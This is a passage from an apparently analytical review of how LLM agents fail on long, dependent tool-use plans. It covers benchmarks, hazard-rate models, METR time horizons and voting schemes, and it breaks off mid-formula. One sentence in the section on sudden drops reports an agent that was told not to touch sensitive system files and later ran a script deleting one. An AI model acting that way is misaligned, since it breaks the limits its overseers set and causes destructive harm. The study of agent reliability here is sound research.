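Most tool-use plans have a source of difficulty that the letter-replacement test lacks, because their later calls need the results of earlier ones.

### What a dependent call requires

At step 0 of the flood plan, the model only has to pick the rainfall forecaster and copy a file name from the request. To get step 2, the flood prediction, right, it has to:

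- work out that the converter produces the data this step needs
- call the converter first
- pass on the converter's output instead of the raw forecast
- ignore other tools that accept the same data but don't help with the task

*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that failures on such tasks often come from building the wrong dependency graph. Results on RecToolBench, the benchmark of recommendation tools, offer some support. On one of its hardest settings, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's most common failure (54.1%) was mishandling dependencies, for example by calling a tool before the information that tool needed was available. Failing to find the item the user wanted was almost as common (53.6%), and the two categories overlap.

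### How one error spreads

In the five-call DisasterBench example, F and U analyze the images that G generates, then f describes F's result and u describes U's. If F goes wrong, so does f, but U and u still work. If G goes wrong, all five results are worthless. An error in one call can spoil every call that depends on it, directly or indirectly, but does not affect independent branches. In a chain, every later call is at risk.

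Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, measured the effect of dependencies between steps. In each of 64 steps, models added a new number to two of their previous 16 answers and kept the last four digits. They could see only their latest eight answers, so they often lacked a number they needed. If each missing number had caused an error only in the step that needed it, the models would have got 36% of steps right, but they got 16%. In one run where the model could see its latest 12 answers, 19 steps were wrong because an input was missing, and 26 more were wrong because an input was already wrong. The model made no arithmetic mistakes.

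Mehrotra and colleagues also ran a task in which models only stored and recalled numbers, so one failed recall couldn't affect the next. Supplying the missing number raised accuracy on the affected steps from 11% to 100%, while supplying an irrelevant number of the same length lowered it to 0%. Models can't be expected to recall a number they can't see, but the test confirms that they used the right value once they had it.

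Some errors do no harm or get repaired. When each step asked for the largest of several numbers, a missing number often made no difference because another one was larger. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted one error near the start of three- to seven-stage pipelines run by Claude models. Three kinds of error, including conflicting outputs, corrupted every later stage. Ambiguous instructions corrupted an average of 3.7 of the five later stages in the longest pipelines. Failed tool calls didn't corrupt any later stages, because the models redid the calculation without the tool.

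Preventing one kind of error can make another spread further. In an example from *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), a user asks for Northwind Global's account and later asks the model to email the account's owner. If the model picks Northwind Labs at the first step, the email goes to Sam instead of Dana. A "lock" that held the model to its first choice kept it from switching to another account later. But when the first choice was wrong, the lock led to three wrong actions.

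The spread of errors from one step to later ones does little to explain low exact-match scores, since the first error already fails the plan. It usually does little to explain low scores on an outcome check either, if the final answer needs every call. Dependencies can lower these scores only by making the first mistake more likely or harder to repair. Testing this requires comparing plans with the same number of calls but different dependencies.

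### How FuncBenchGen works

Maekawa and colleagues built FuncBenchGen to make such plans. It generates each task as follows:

1. It takes a chosen number of required calls and a chosen dependency depth, and builds a chain of that depth.
2. It attaches the remaining required functions as sources of further inputs, without lengthening the longest path. It then adds some extra arrows at random.
3. It adds distractors, which are functions the task doesn't need.
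4. It gives each function an invented name, such as `func_yep`, and a description that states only the types of its inputs and output.

The model receives the functions, some starting values and the name of a target variable, but not the graph. It has to infer the connections by matching types. For example, if one function produces `type_beo` with `subtype_dej` and another takes the same type and subtype as input, the first feeds the second. The functions are new, so they weren't in its training data, and their names are uninformative.

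Every value is a three-digit number. A function returns the correct number only if all its inputs are correct. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number, with no error message. The model can make several calls at once and see the results before continuing, and it can make up to twice as many calls as the task requires. It succeeds if its final answer is correct, whatever calls it made.

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models from 2025. GPT-5 did best by a wide margin:

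| Required calls | Runs per model | GPT-5 success | GPT-5's implied rate per call | Gemini 2.5 Pro success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 72.5% | 0.94 | 46.5% |
| 10 | 450 | 38.2% | 0.91 | 14.4% |
| 20 | 500 | 15.0% | 0.91 | 6.0% |

The implied rate is the constant success rate per call that would produce the overall result. If this rate stayed the same as plans got longer, doubling the number of calls would square the overall score. GPT-5 scored 72.5% at five calls, so a constant rate would give 52.6% at 10, but it scored only 38.2%. From 10 calls to 20, its decline almost exactly matches a constant rate, which would give 14.6%.

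The close match between 10 and 20 calls may be partly luck. Each figure averages over easy and hard graphs, with depths from 1 to 4 for five calls and from 1 to 19 for 20 calls, so the longer tasks are also deeper on average.

### Ten calls at different depths

The results for ten calls show the effect of depth when length is fixed. GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time at depth 1, where nine independent functions feed the target function, but less than 30% of the time at depths of 4 to 8. It did slightly better when the graph was almost a single chain than at depths of 5 to 7.

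The number of calls can't explain this fall, because every task required ten. The drop from 90% to 30% success implies that the error rate per call rose from about 1% to more than 11%. Errors spreading from one call to later ones can't explain much of the fall either, because the target depends on all ten calls at every depth, so one uncorrected mistake anywhere ruins the answer.

Each point on this curve represents 50 runs (five graphs in each of ten distractor settings). The appendix plots 95% confidence intervals but doesn't list their values. By a standard formula, the interval for 50 runs is about 79 to 96% when the result is 90%, and about 19 to 44% when it is 30%. The fall is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the slight recovery near the end could easily be.

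We can be less sure that depth itself causes the fall, because other features of the graph change with it. At depth 1, nine of the ten functions need only values that the prompt supplies under matching names, so the model has to trace inputs for just one function. The generator can also add up to 20 extra arrows to a ten-call graph, but it can't add any at depth 1 without making the graph deeper. Graphs of medium depth can therefore have more branches and many more bindings. The experiment shows that dependencies make calls harder, but it doesn't separate the effect of a long path from that of passing more values.

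### Distractors and values that aren't known yet

FuncBenchGen includes two kinds of distractors, which are functions the task doesn't need. Connected distractors accept the output of a required function, while disconnected ones share no types with the required functions. Connected distractors hurt most models' performance more than disconnected ones did. GPT-5 did slightly better with disconnected distractors than with none.

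A model would never meet a connected distractor if it worked backward from the target, since each subtype belongs to only one variable. But if it works forward, looking for a use for each new value, it will meet them constantly. In one failed run, GPT-5 obtained a correct value on its fifth call, but when it needed that value on its ninth call, it used a number from a distractor instead.

Distractors aren't the main reason for GPT-5's failures, though. With ten required calls and no distractors, it succeeded in only 13 of 45 runs. Those runs needed every available function, so GPT-5 must have failed by calling functions in the wrong order, giving them the wrong values or leaving some out. In DisasterBench, by contrast, the most common first failure was a wrong tool.

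Maekawa and colleagues also sorted the faulty calls by type. Of GPT-5's 6,054 faulty calls, 79.6% used a variable that had no value yet because no earlier call had produced one. In the other 20.4%, the variable had a known value but the model supplied the wrong one. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent function or gave a function the wrong number of inputs. Variables without known values were also the most common problem for the other six models, accounting for 67 to 81% of faulty calls.

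These percentages are based on calls rather than tasks. GPT-5 made about eight faulty calls for each of the 758 tasks it failed, and a single early mistake may have led to several of them. The categories also leave out wrong tool choices, because calling a distractor with valid inputs doesn't count as an error. The percentages therefore can't show whether ordering mistakes are more common than choosing the wrong tool.

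### Restating known values

If models lose track of what they know, reminding them should help. Maekawa and colleagues changed each function to return a list of all the values found so far along with its usual output. On tasks with five required calls, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%, halving its failures.

Each condition had 80 runs, so the 19-point gain has a margin of error of about 14 points. Most other models improved too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. The results with ten calls were similar.

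The list contained only information already in the conversation, so GPT-5 must have failed some tasks because it didn't keep track of what it had been given. This is good evidence of a weakness in state tracking. It is less clear what kind of weakness this is, because a list of known values also shows which values are missing, and so could help a model call functions in the right order as well as copy numbers correctly. The list also repeats wrong values, which could entrench an early mistake, much as the lock did with the wrong Northwind account.

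Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration*, found that Qwen3-8B, using real travel-booking tools, made errors in 7.9% of the values it took from earlier results and 14.7% of those it took from the user's request. They conclude that passing values between calls is not the main bottleneck.

This is a fair challenge to FuncBenchGen, but the comparison may make the model look better than it is. It covers only calls the model made to the right function, and Qwen3-8B often stopped before finishing, so the dependent calls it never reached don't count as errors. Copying a hotel's ID from a labeled result is also easier than matching invented types. Even with these tools, accuracy fell as dependency depth increased.

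### Nested calls in NESTFUL

NESTFUL tests dependent calls using functions with meaningful names. GPT-4o matched the full reference sequence on 28% of problems and reached the correct answer on 60%. Basu and colleagues report that the best models got about 75% of answers right on problems with a single dependency, but did much worse on problems with two or more. The models also did worse when a call needed the outputs of two other calls rather than one.

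Dependencies probably explain only part of the drop. NESTFUL combines 1,415 mathematics problems, which average 5.1 calls, with 446 coding problems, which average 2.1. Most problems with a single dependency are therefore likely to be short coding problems, and most deeper ones longer mathematics problems.

Some of the difficulty also comes from notation. The models had trouble assigning labels to calls and using those labels in later arguments. Mixtral-8x22B's success rate rose from 7% to 30% when it received each result before making the next call and no longer had to write labels. DeepSeek-V3's rose only from 43% to 46%, so the notation wasn't much of an obstacle for that model.

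More recent results for a small model show a similar gap between independent and nested calls. Popescu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got about 90% of tasks right on the parts of another benchmark, BFCL, that require several independent calls. On NESTFUL, it scored 0.98 out of 1 for naming the right functions, but matched the full sequence on only 25% of problems and got 35% of the answers right. The two benchmarks differ in more than their dependencies, but the NESTFUL scores alone show that few of the model's failures there came from choosing the wrong functions.

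Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *TIER* that a version of Qwen3-8B they trained scored 75% on NESTFUL, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. They label both figures exact match, but the 60% is GPT-4o's rate of correct answers, so the comparison is fair only if the 75% also measures correct answers.

### Artificial functions and older models

FuncBenchGen's invented functions make it a clean but unusual experiment. A model can infer a lot about what should come before `Flood_depth_prediction` from its name, which it can't do for `func_yep`. Real tools also tend to return an error or an obviously odd result when they get bad inputs.

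Kulkarni and colleagues tested GPT-5 on DepthBench, which has 163 realistic tools and distractors that share input formats and output types with the right tools. Given three worked examples, GPT-5 got 88 to 97% of tasks right at every length from one call to five. This is well above its 72.5% on FuncBenchGen's five-call tasks, so FuncBenchGen probably overstates how often GPT-5 would fail on short plans with familiar tools. With six calls, its accuracy on DepthBench fell to 60%. The size of this drop is very uncertain because, judging from the published figures, there were only about ten tasks of that length. Those tasks also combine branching patterns that the shorter ones don't.

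The FuncBenchGen results also don't directly cover models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from coding. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) joined functions into chains, with each function's output becoming the next one's input, and asked models to supply the annotations needed to prove the whole program correct. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of programs with one function, 69% with two and 35% with three. If errors were independent, the expected rates for the longer chains would have been 88% and 83%. No model completed a proof for a program with ten functions.

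Chaining makes each part of this task harder. The proof about the first function has to establish whatever the second function requires, not just something true. Steps can also interfere with each other when no data passes between them. In Fang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug when it faced one at a time, but fixed all three in only 78.6% of tasks that combined three bugs in overlapping files.

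*EvoWeb* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of dependencies in realistic work. Coding agents received a series of requests to extend a web application, and some requests built on more of the earlier features than others. *EvoWeb* compared only the eighth to tenth requests, so that all came late in the series, and found that those with more dependencies were harder, especially for weaker models.

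Chaining doesn't always lower accuracy by more than independent errors would. When Fang and colleagues asked models to choose one of seven labels for how a program's running time grows with its input, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 69% with one function to 57.5% with three, whereas independent errors would have lowered it to 33%. A model can misjudge one of the functions and still choose the right label, so a mistake along the way is less likely to make the final answer wrong than it is in a proof or a FuncBenchGen task.

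## Whether the error rate rises during a run

A model may also become more likely to make mistakes as a run goes on, even if every step is equally difficult. Accuracy would then fall faster than the geometric prediction.

### Three shapes of hazard

Hazard is the probability that a model fails at the next step, given that it has made no mistake so far. It equals one minus the step accuracy. Suppose three models each have a hazard of 5% at the first step of a ten-step plan. The first model's hazard stays at 5%. The second's rises by one percentage point per step. The third's is 5% divided by the step number, so it falls to 2.5% at the second step and 0.5% at the tenth.

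| Hazard | At step 1 | At step 5 | At step 10 | Plans still right after 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 5% | 5% | 77% | 60% |
| Rising | 5% | 9% | 14% | 70% | 37% |
| Falling | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 89% | 86% |

With a constant hazard, the success curve drops fastest at the start and then flattens. With this rising hazard, the curve is nearly straight, falling 5 to 7 points at every step. If the hazard rose faster, the curve would stay high at first and then drop sharply. With the falling hazard, most of the losses come early and the curve soon levels off.

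In a real plan, the hazard also depends on what the next step is. In the earlier flood example, it varied from step to step: 2%, 10%, 5% and 3%. So the best evidence on whether models get worse during a run comes from tasks that repeat one step many times.

A long task can also be harder from the first step. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10, so the size of the puzzle mattered as well as the number of moves already made. Lower accuracy on longer tasks therefore doesn't show that the error rate rises during a run.

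### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues also ran their word-adding test one word at a time. A dictionary in the prompt listed 100 words, each worth a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to reply with the running total so far. Because the model was given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words to add), it could go wrong only in carrying out the plan, by looking up the wrong number, adding incorrectly or losing track of the total.

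The experiment tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model ran 100 times without writing out its reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the chance of a first mistake were the same on every turn, it would have to be at least 4.5% to produce that result.

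The first turn is easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. The totals also tend to grow during a run, which may make the additions slightly harder. Still, models were nearly perfect at both looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers when Sinha and colleagues tested these tasks separately. Accuracy declined slowly when models had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

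### Long conversations and earlier mistakes

Models might get worse during a run because the conversation grows longer or because it contains more of their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share of them were wrong, and then asked for the answer at a later turn, such as turn 100. A drop in accuracy when every earlier answer was right couldn't be due to the model's mistakes, while a further drop as the share of wrong answers rose would show that the errors contributed.

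A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the true total was 41 but the history showed 40, and the next word was worth 12, a reply of 52 counted as correct.

| Models | Turn 100 after a history with no errors | Effect of planting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, no reasoning | Less accurate than at the start, but better with size | Accuracy falls |
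| Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Nearly perfect | Accuracy falls |
| Qwen3 models with reasoning | No loss from planted errors to recover | No clear effect, even if every earlier answer is wrong |

Increasing model size therefore largely solved the problem of long conversations, at least up to 100 turns, but not the problem of earlier mistakes leading to new ones, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text also tends to continue a pattern of errors, much as it picks up a pattern from worked examples in a prompt.

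When the Qwen3 models used reasoning, they no longer did worse after a history of errors. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks rather than to continue text. It may also be because the software deleted their reasoning after each turn, so they approached each turn afresh. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to work step by step still did worse after a history of errors that included written working, although it is hard to plant errors in such working without making it contradict itself.

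Reasoning also let models do much more in a single reply. DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100 numbers at once, far more than DeepSeek-V3 could without reasoning.

Only the tests with an error-free history measure hazard, because hazard is the error rate among runs that have gone right so far. In these tests, hazard rises for the smaller models and stays close to zero for the larger ones. The tests also avoid a common problem with ordinary runs, which is that the runs with no errors by turn 100 may be the easiest ones. But part of the rise for smaller models may come from the unusually easy first turn, and the tests can't show what happens to the larger models beyond 100 turns.

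### Why mistakes lead to more mistakes

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert, had long known of a similar problem. A human driver seldom drifts toward the edge of the road, so a program that copies the driver has few examples of how to steer back. If a small mistake takes the car toward the edge, the program is in an unfamiliar situation and is more likely to make another.

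Suppose the program has a chance ε of making its first mistake at each step and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

Suppose each step in a ten-step run has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake. In the worst case, every step after a mistake is also wrong, and the run has at most 0.55 wrong steps on average. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average would be 0.1. The worst-case average grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so it rises quickly as tasks get longer.

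Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to exposure bias, the equivalent problem in text generation. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its errors.

Like other errors that follow a first mistake, these don't affect an exact-match score. In the example, the chance of completing all ten steps without a mistake is about 90% whether or not one mistake leads to others. These later errors matter more for outcome checks and for long conversations containing several tasks, where a mistake in one task could lower accuracy on the next.

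Something like self-conditioning seems to occur in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But nobody reran these tasks with the early mistakes removed, so the agents might have become stuck even without them.

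### Ord's constant hazard

The case for a constant hazard comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, in which Toby Ord fitted his half-life model to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The hazard is measured per minute of the time a human would need for the task, regardless of how long the agent takes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that took people 59 minutes. With a constant hazard, it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, which is reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes. For 99% success, the tasks could be only 51 seconds long. Ord found that his constant-hazard curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number rather than two.

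People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate at that length was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task. He also pointed out that the group included people of different abilities, which would make its success rate fall more slowly with task length even if each person's hazard were constant.

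The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent. *Beyond pass@1*, a study of agents on tasks of different lengths, notes that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. A constant hazard per human minute would therefore imply very different hazards per call for the two kinds of task.

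METR also records only whether an agent passed the whole task, not when it went wrong. Ord therefore estimated the hazard by comparing short tasks with other, longer tasks, and nobody observed an agent's error rate staying constant during a run.

### The evidence for falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive. If h is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, the chance of success at length t is

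S(t) = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises with length if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. For people, k was about 0.37. The practical difference is large:

| Task length, as a multiple of h | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Same length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
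| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because k was below 1 for every model. He noted that k had changed little as models improved. The progress had come mainly from a lower hazard at every length rather than from a change in the shape of the hazard curve.

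The data don't clearly favor the Weibull curve, either. Hamilton found that it fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for another seven. The curves give similar predictions near 50% success but differ widely at high reliability. According to Ord, the task length for 99% success is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

### Why hazard can appear to fall

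As noted earlier, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of eight hours, with a constant hazard in each group:

| Task length | Success in the mixture | Constant-hazard prediction from the one-hour result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 12% |
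| 8 hours | 25% | 1% |

At eight hours, nearly all the successes come from the easier group. Zhao showed that METR's curves can't rule out such a mixture, and Hamilton acknowledges that the data can't separate how long a task takes from how difficult it is.

Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks labeled as four hours long may therefore take one hour, and vice versa. These errors make the success curve less steep. METR expects the noise to lower its estimates of 80% lengths and to raise its estimates of 50% lengths for the most capable models. A wider gap between those lengths lowers the estimated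 k, so noise alone could make the hazard appear to fall.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reports that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A model that is good at three-minute tasks would appear to face almost no hazard for the next 27 minutes, and then a higher one. Neither Ord's curve nor Hamilton's can have that shape, because a constant k allows the hazard to change in only one direction.

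### METR's horizons in late 2026

METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Cotra (2026) later reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

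| Model | 50% time horizon | Hazard per human minute, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 1.2% |
| o3 | 110 minutes | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | 0.03% |

The last column is only a rough conversion because METR has changed its tasks over time, but the roughly 40-fold drop in the average hazard is far too large for those changes alone to explain. The drop does not indicate whether the hazard rises or falls within a task, because a longer horizon is compatible with any of the three shapes.

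Horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR tried 11 alternatives to its usual curve and found that reasonable choices changed that model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. When METR counted the model as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

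The overall trend is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

The horizons also depend on the kind of work METR tests. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on work requiring judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

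### The claim of faster decay in *Beyond pass@1*

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. (Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.) They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. The tasks fell into four groups by estimated human time, from five minutes or less to two hours or more.

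With the simpler harness, average success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. Six of the ten models did better on very long tasks than on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, scored 37% on long tasks and 55% on very long ones. Even an error rate that falls during a run can't explain such an increase, because adding steps to a task can't raise the chance of getting them all right. The very long tasks must have been easier in some other way.

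Khanal and colleagues support their claim with two examples. They treat long tasks as four times the length of short ones, so Qwen3 30B, which scored 75.8% on short tasks, should score 33% on long ones (0.758⁴). It scored 22%. They treat medium tasks as twice the length of short ones, so Mistral Nemo should score 29% on medium tasks, but it scored 12%.

The other models mostly don't follow this pattern. Applying the same factor of four to all ten gives these results for long tasks:

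| Model | Short tasks | Prediction for long tasks | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 82% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12% |
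| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2% |

Eight of the ten models did at least slightly better than predicted. The factor of four also favors the claim if length means human time, because the long tasks take at least 30 minutes and the short ones at most five, a ratio of at least six. With a factor of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B falls to 19%, below its observed 22%. The claim looks stronger for medium tasks, where six of the ten models fell below the prediction for a doubling in length, though GLM-4.5 Air was below it by only a fraction of a point.

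Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed extra decline to positive correlation between errors in different steps, but such correlation would have the opposite effect. At a fixed error rate, it leaves more runs free of errors, as with the clustered errors discussed earlier, even though the number of errors varies more between runs. Their formula for the chance of failure also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it eventually exceeds 1, the maximum for a probability. With an error rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 and 50 steps, it gives about 1.5.

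They also cite the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed any part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, this rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But an agent that fails at the first part hasn't had time to get worse. GLM-4.5 Air failed about a third of the very long tasks, so roughly three-quarters of its failures came before it had finished anything. If anything, this suggests that the risk of failure was highest at the start, perhaps because some tasks were beyond the model. It scored 50% on longer web research tasks but 91% on longer document tasks.

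Another of their measures, the "meltdown" rate, looks more like evidence of a late collapse. DeepSeek V3's rate was 19% on very long tasks, with meltdowns typically starting at step 17. But a run can cross the threshold when an agent uses four different tools in five calls, which may be sensible, and an agent stuck repeating one call would score low. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates but were also the two best models on very long tasks by partial credit.

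### Sudden drops as tasks gain more parts

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found a steeper decline. They built families of tasks with increasing numbers of parts in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. Across more than 3,100 runs, the performance of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models held up fairly well as the first few parts were added, then dropped sharply. The drop came earliest for websites and robotics.

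Accuracy that stays level and then drops sharply as tasks gain parts doesn't fit a constant error rate. At a constant rate, an agent that completes 95% of one-part tasks should complete 86% of three-part tasks, but Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a robot agent that was reliable with one action and failed completely with three. However, they report success by the number of parts, not where each run first went wrong. The added parts may have been harder, or may have made the whole task harder from the start. Combining tasks can also require extra work, such as checking that stacking one set of blocks hasn't knocked over another.

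They also sorted failures into seven overlapping types, using a language model as the judge, which agreed well with a human annotator on 40 runs. Planning errors, forgotten instructions and limited memory accounted for many of the failures. Forgetting could raise the error rate late in a run. In one case, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later wrote and ran a script that deleted one. Another category, "history error accumulation", covers cases such as an agent that treats a failed command as successful and builds on it. This category describes what follows a mistake, so it can't explain the first mistake.

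### Which shape fits which task

There is good evidence of a rising hazard only for repetitive tasks in which a smaller model must track a changing value without reasoning. That evidence comes from tests with an error-free history, not from tests of self-conditioning. For larger models on the same task, the hazard was nearly flat for 100 turns.

On METR's software tasks, agents' success rate falls as the time a human needs for the task increases, but more slowly than it would if the chance of failure per minute of human time were constant. The curve does reliably have this shape, but that doesn't establish that agents become more reliable as they work, because a mixture of tasks and noisy task lengths could also explain it.

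We don't yet know how the error rate changes during a tool-use plan. In Mittal's test with hidden chains, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps and 13% at 16. If the first eight steps were equally hard in both cases, the error rate must have risen from about 2% per step in the first half of the longer chain to about 21% in the second. But if the longer chain was harder from the beginning, the error rate may not have risen during the run. Only the position of the first error in each run could distinguish these explanations.

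## How feedback, voting and training change the curve

If every step carries a fixed risk of an uncorrected error, plans must eventually fail as they get longer. But models and the software around them can correct some errors, and the risk at each step can become so small that failure is likely only in plans longer than anyone needs.

### The arithmetic of repair

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and that it catches and repairs a share r of those errors before they do any harm. The error rate that matters is then e(1 − r), and a plan of d steps succeeds with probability

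[1 − e(1 − r)]^d

With a 10% per-step error rate and no repair, 35% of ten-step plans succeed. Repairing half the errors raises the success rate to 60%, and repairing nine-tenths raises it to 90%.

If a model repairs a fixed share of its errors below 100%, its success rate falls more slowly as plans get longer but still approaches zero. To keep success at 90% as plans grow from ten steps to 100, the model would have to repair about 99% of its errors instead of 90%.

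A model that checks its work can also introduce errors into steps that were right. If it fixes a share r of its wrong steps and spoils a share f of its correct ones, an error rate of e becomes e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f. With r at 50% and f at 5%, checking lowers an error rate of 10% only to 9.5%.

### The arithmetic of voting

Another approach is to ask for each step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent attempts, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right if all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

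0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Success on ten-step plans then rises from 35% to 75%. With five attempts per step, it rises to 92%.

How much voting helps depends heavily on whether the model's errors are independent across samples. Suppose half of the errors are random and the other half occur at steps where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because a tool's description is misleading. Voting removes most of the random errors but none of the repeated ones.

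| Source of the 10% error rate | Ten steps, one attempt each | Three votes each | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips only | 35% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Half slips, half fixed mistakes | 35% | 55% | 60% |
| Fixed mistakes only | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model is right 40% of the time at some step and its wrong answers agree, a majority vote over three samples is right only 35% of the time.

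### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to complete the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, getting all 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves right. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't produce a long train of thought before answering. Most of the reasoning models that the Apple team had tested collapsed before nine disks, or 511 moves.

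Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. Each call to the model makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns its move and the new position, which go into the next prompt.
2. The system discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking for responses until one answer has k more votes than any other.

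The strategy leaves the model little to decide. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Let p be the probability that a single response is right, and assume that the right answer competes with just one wrong answer. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

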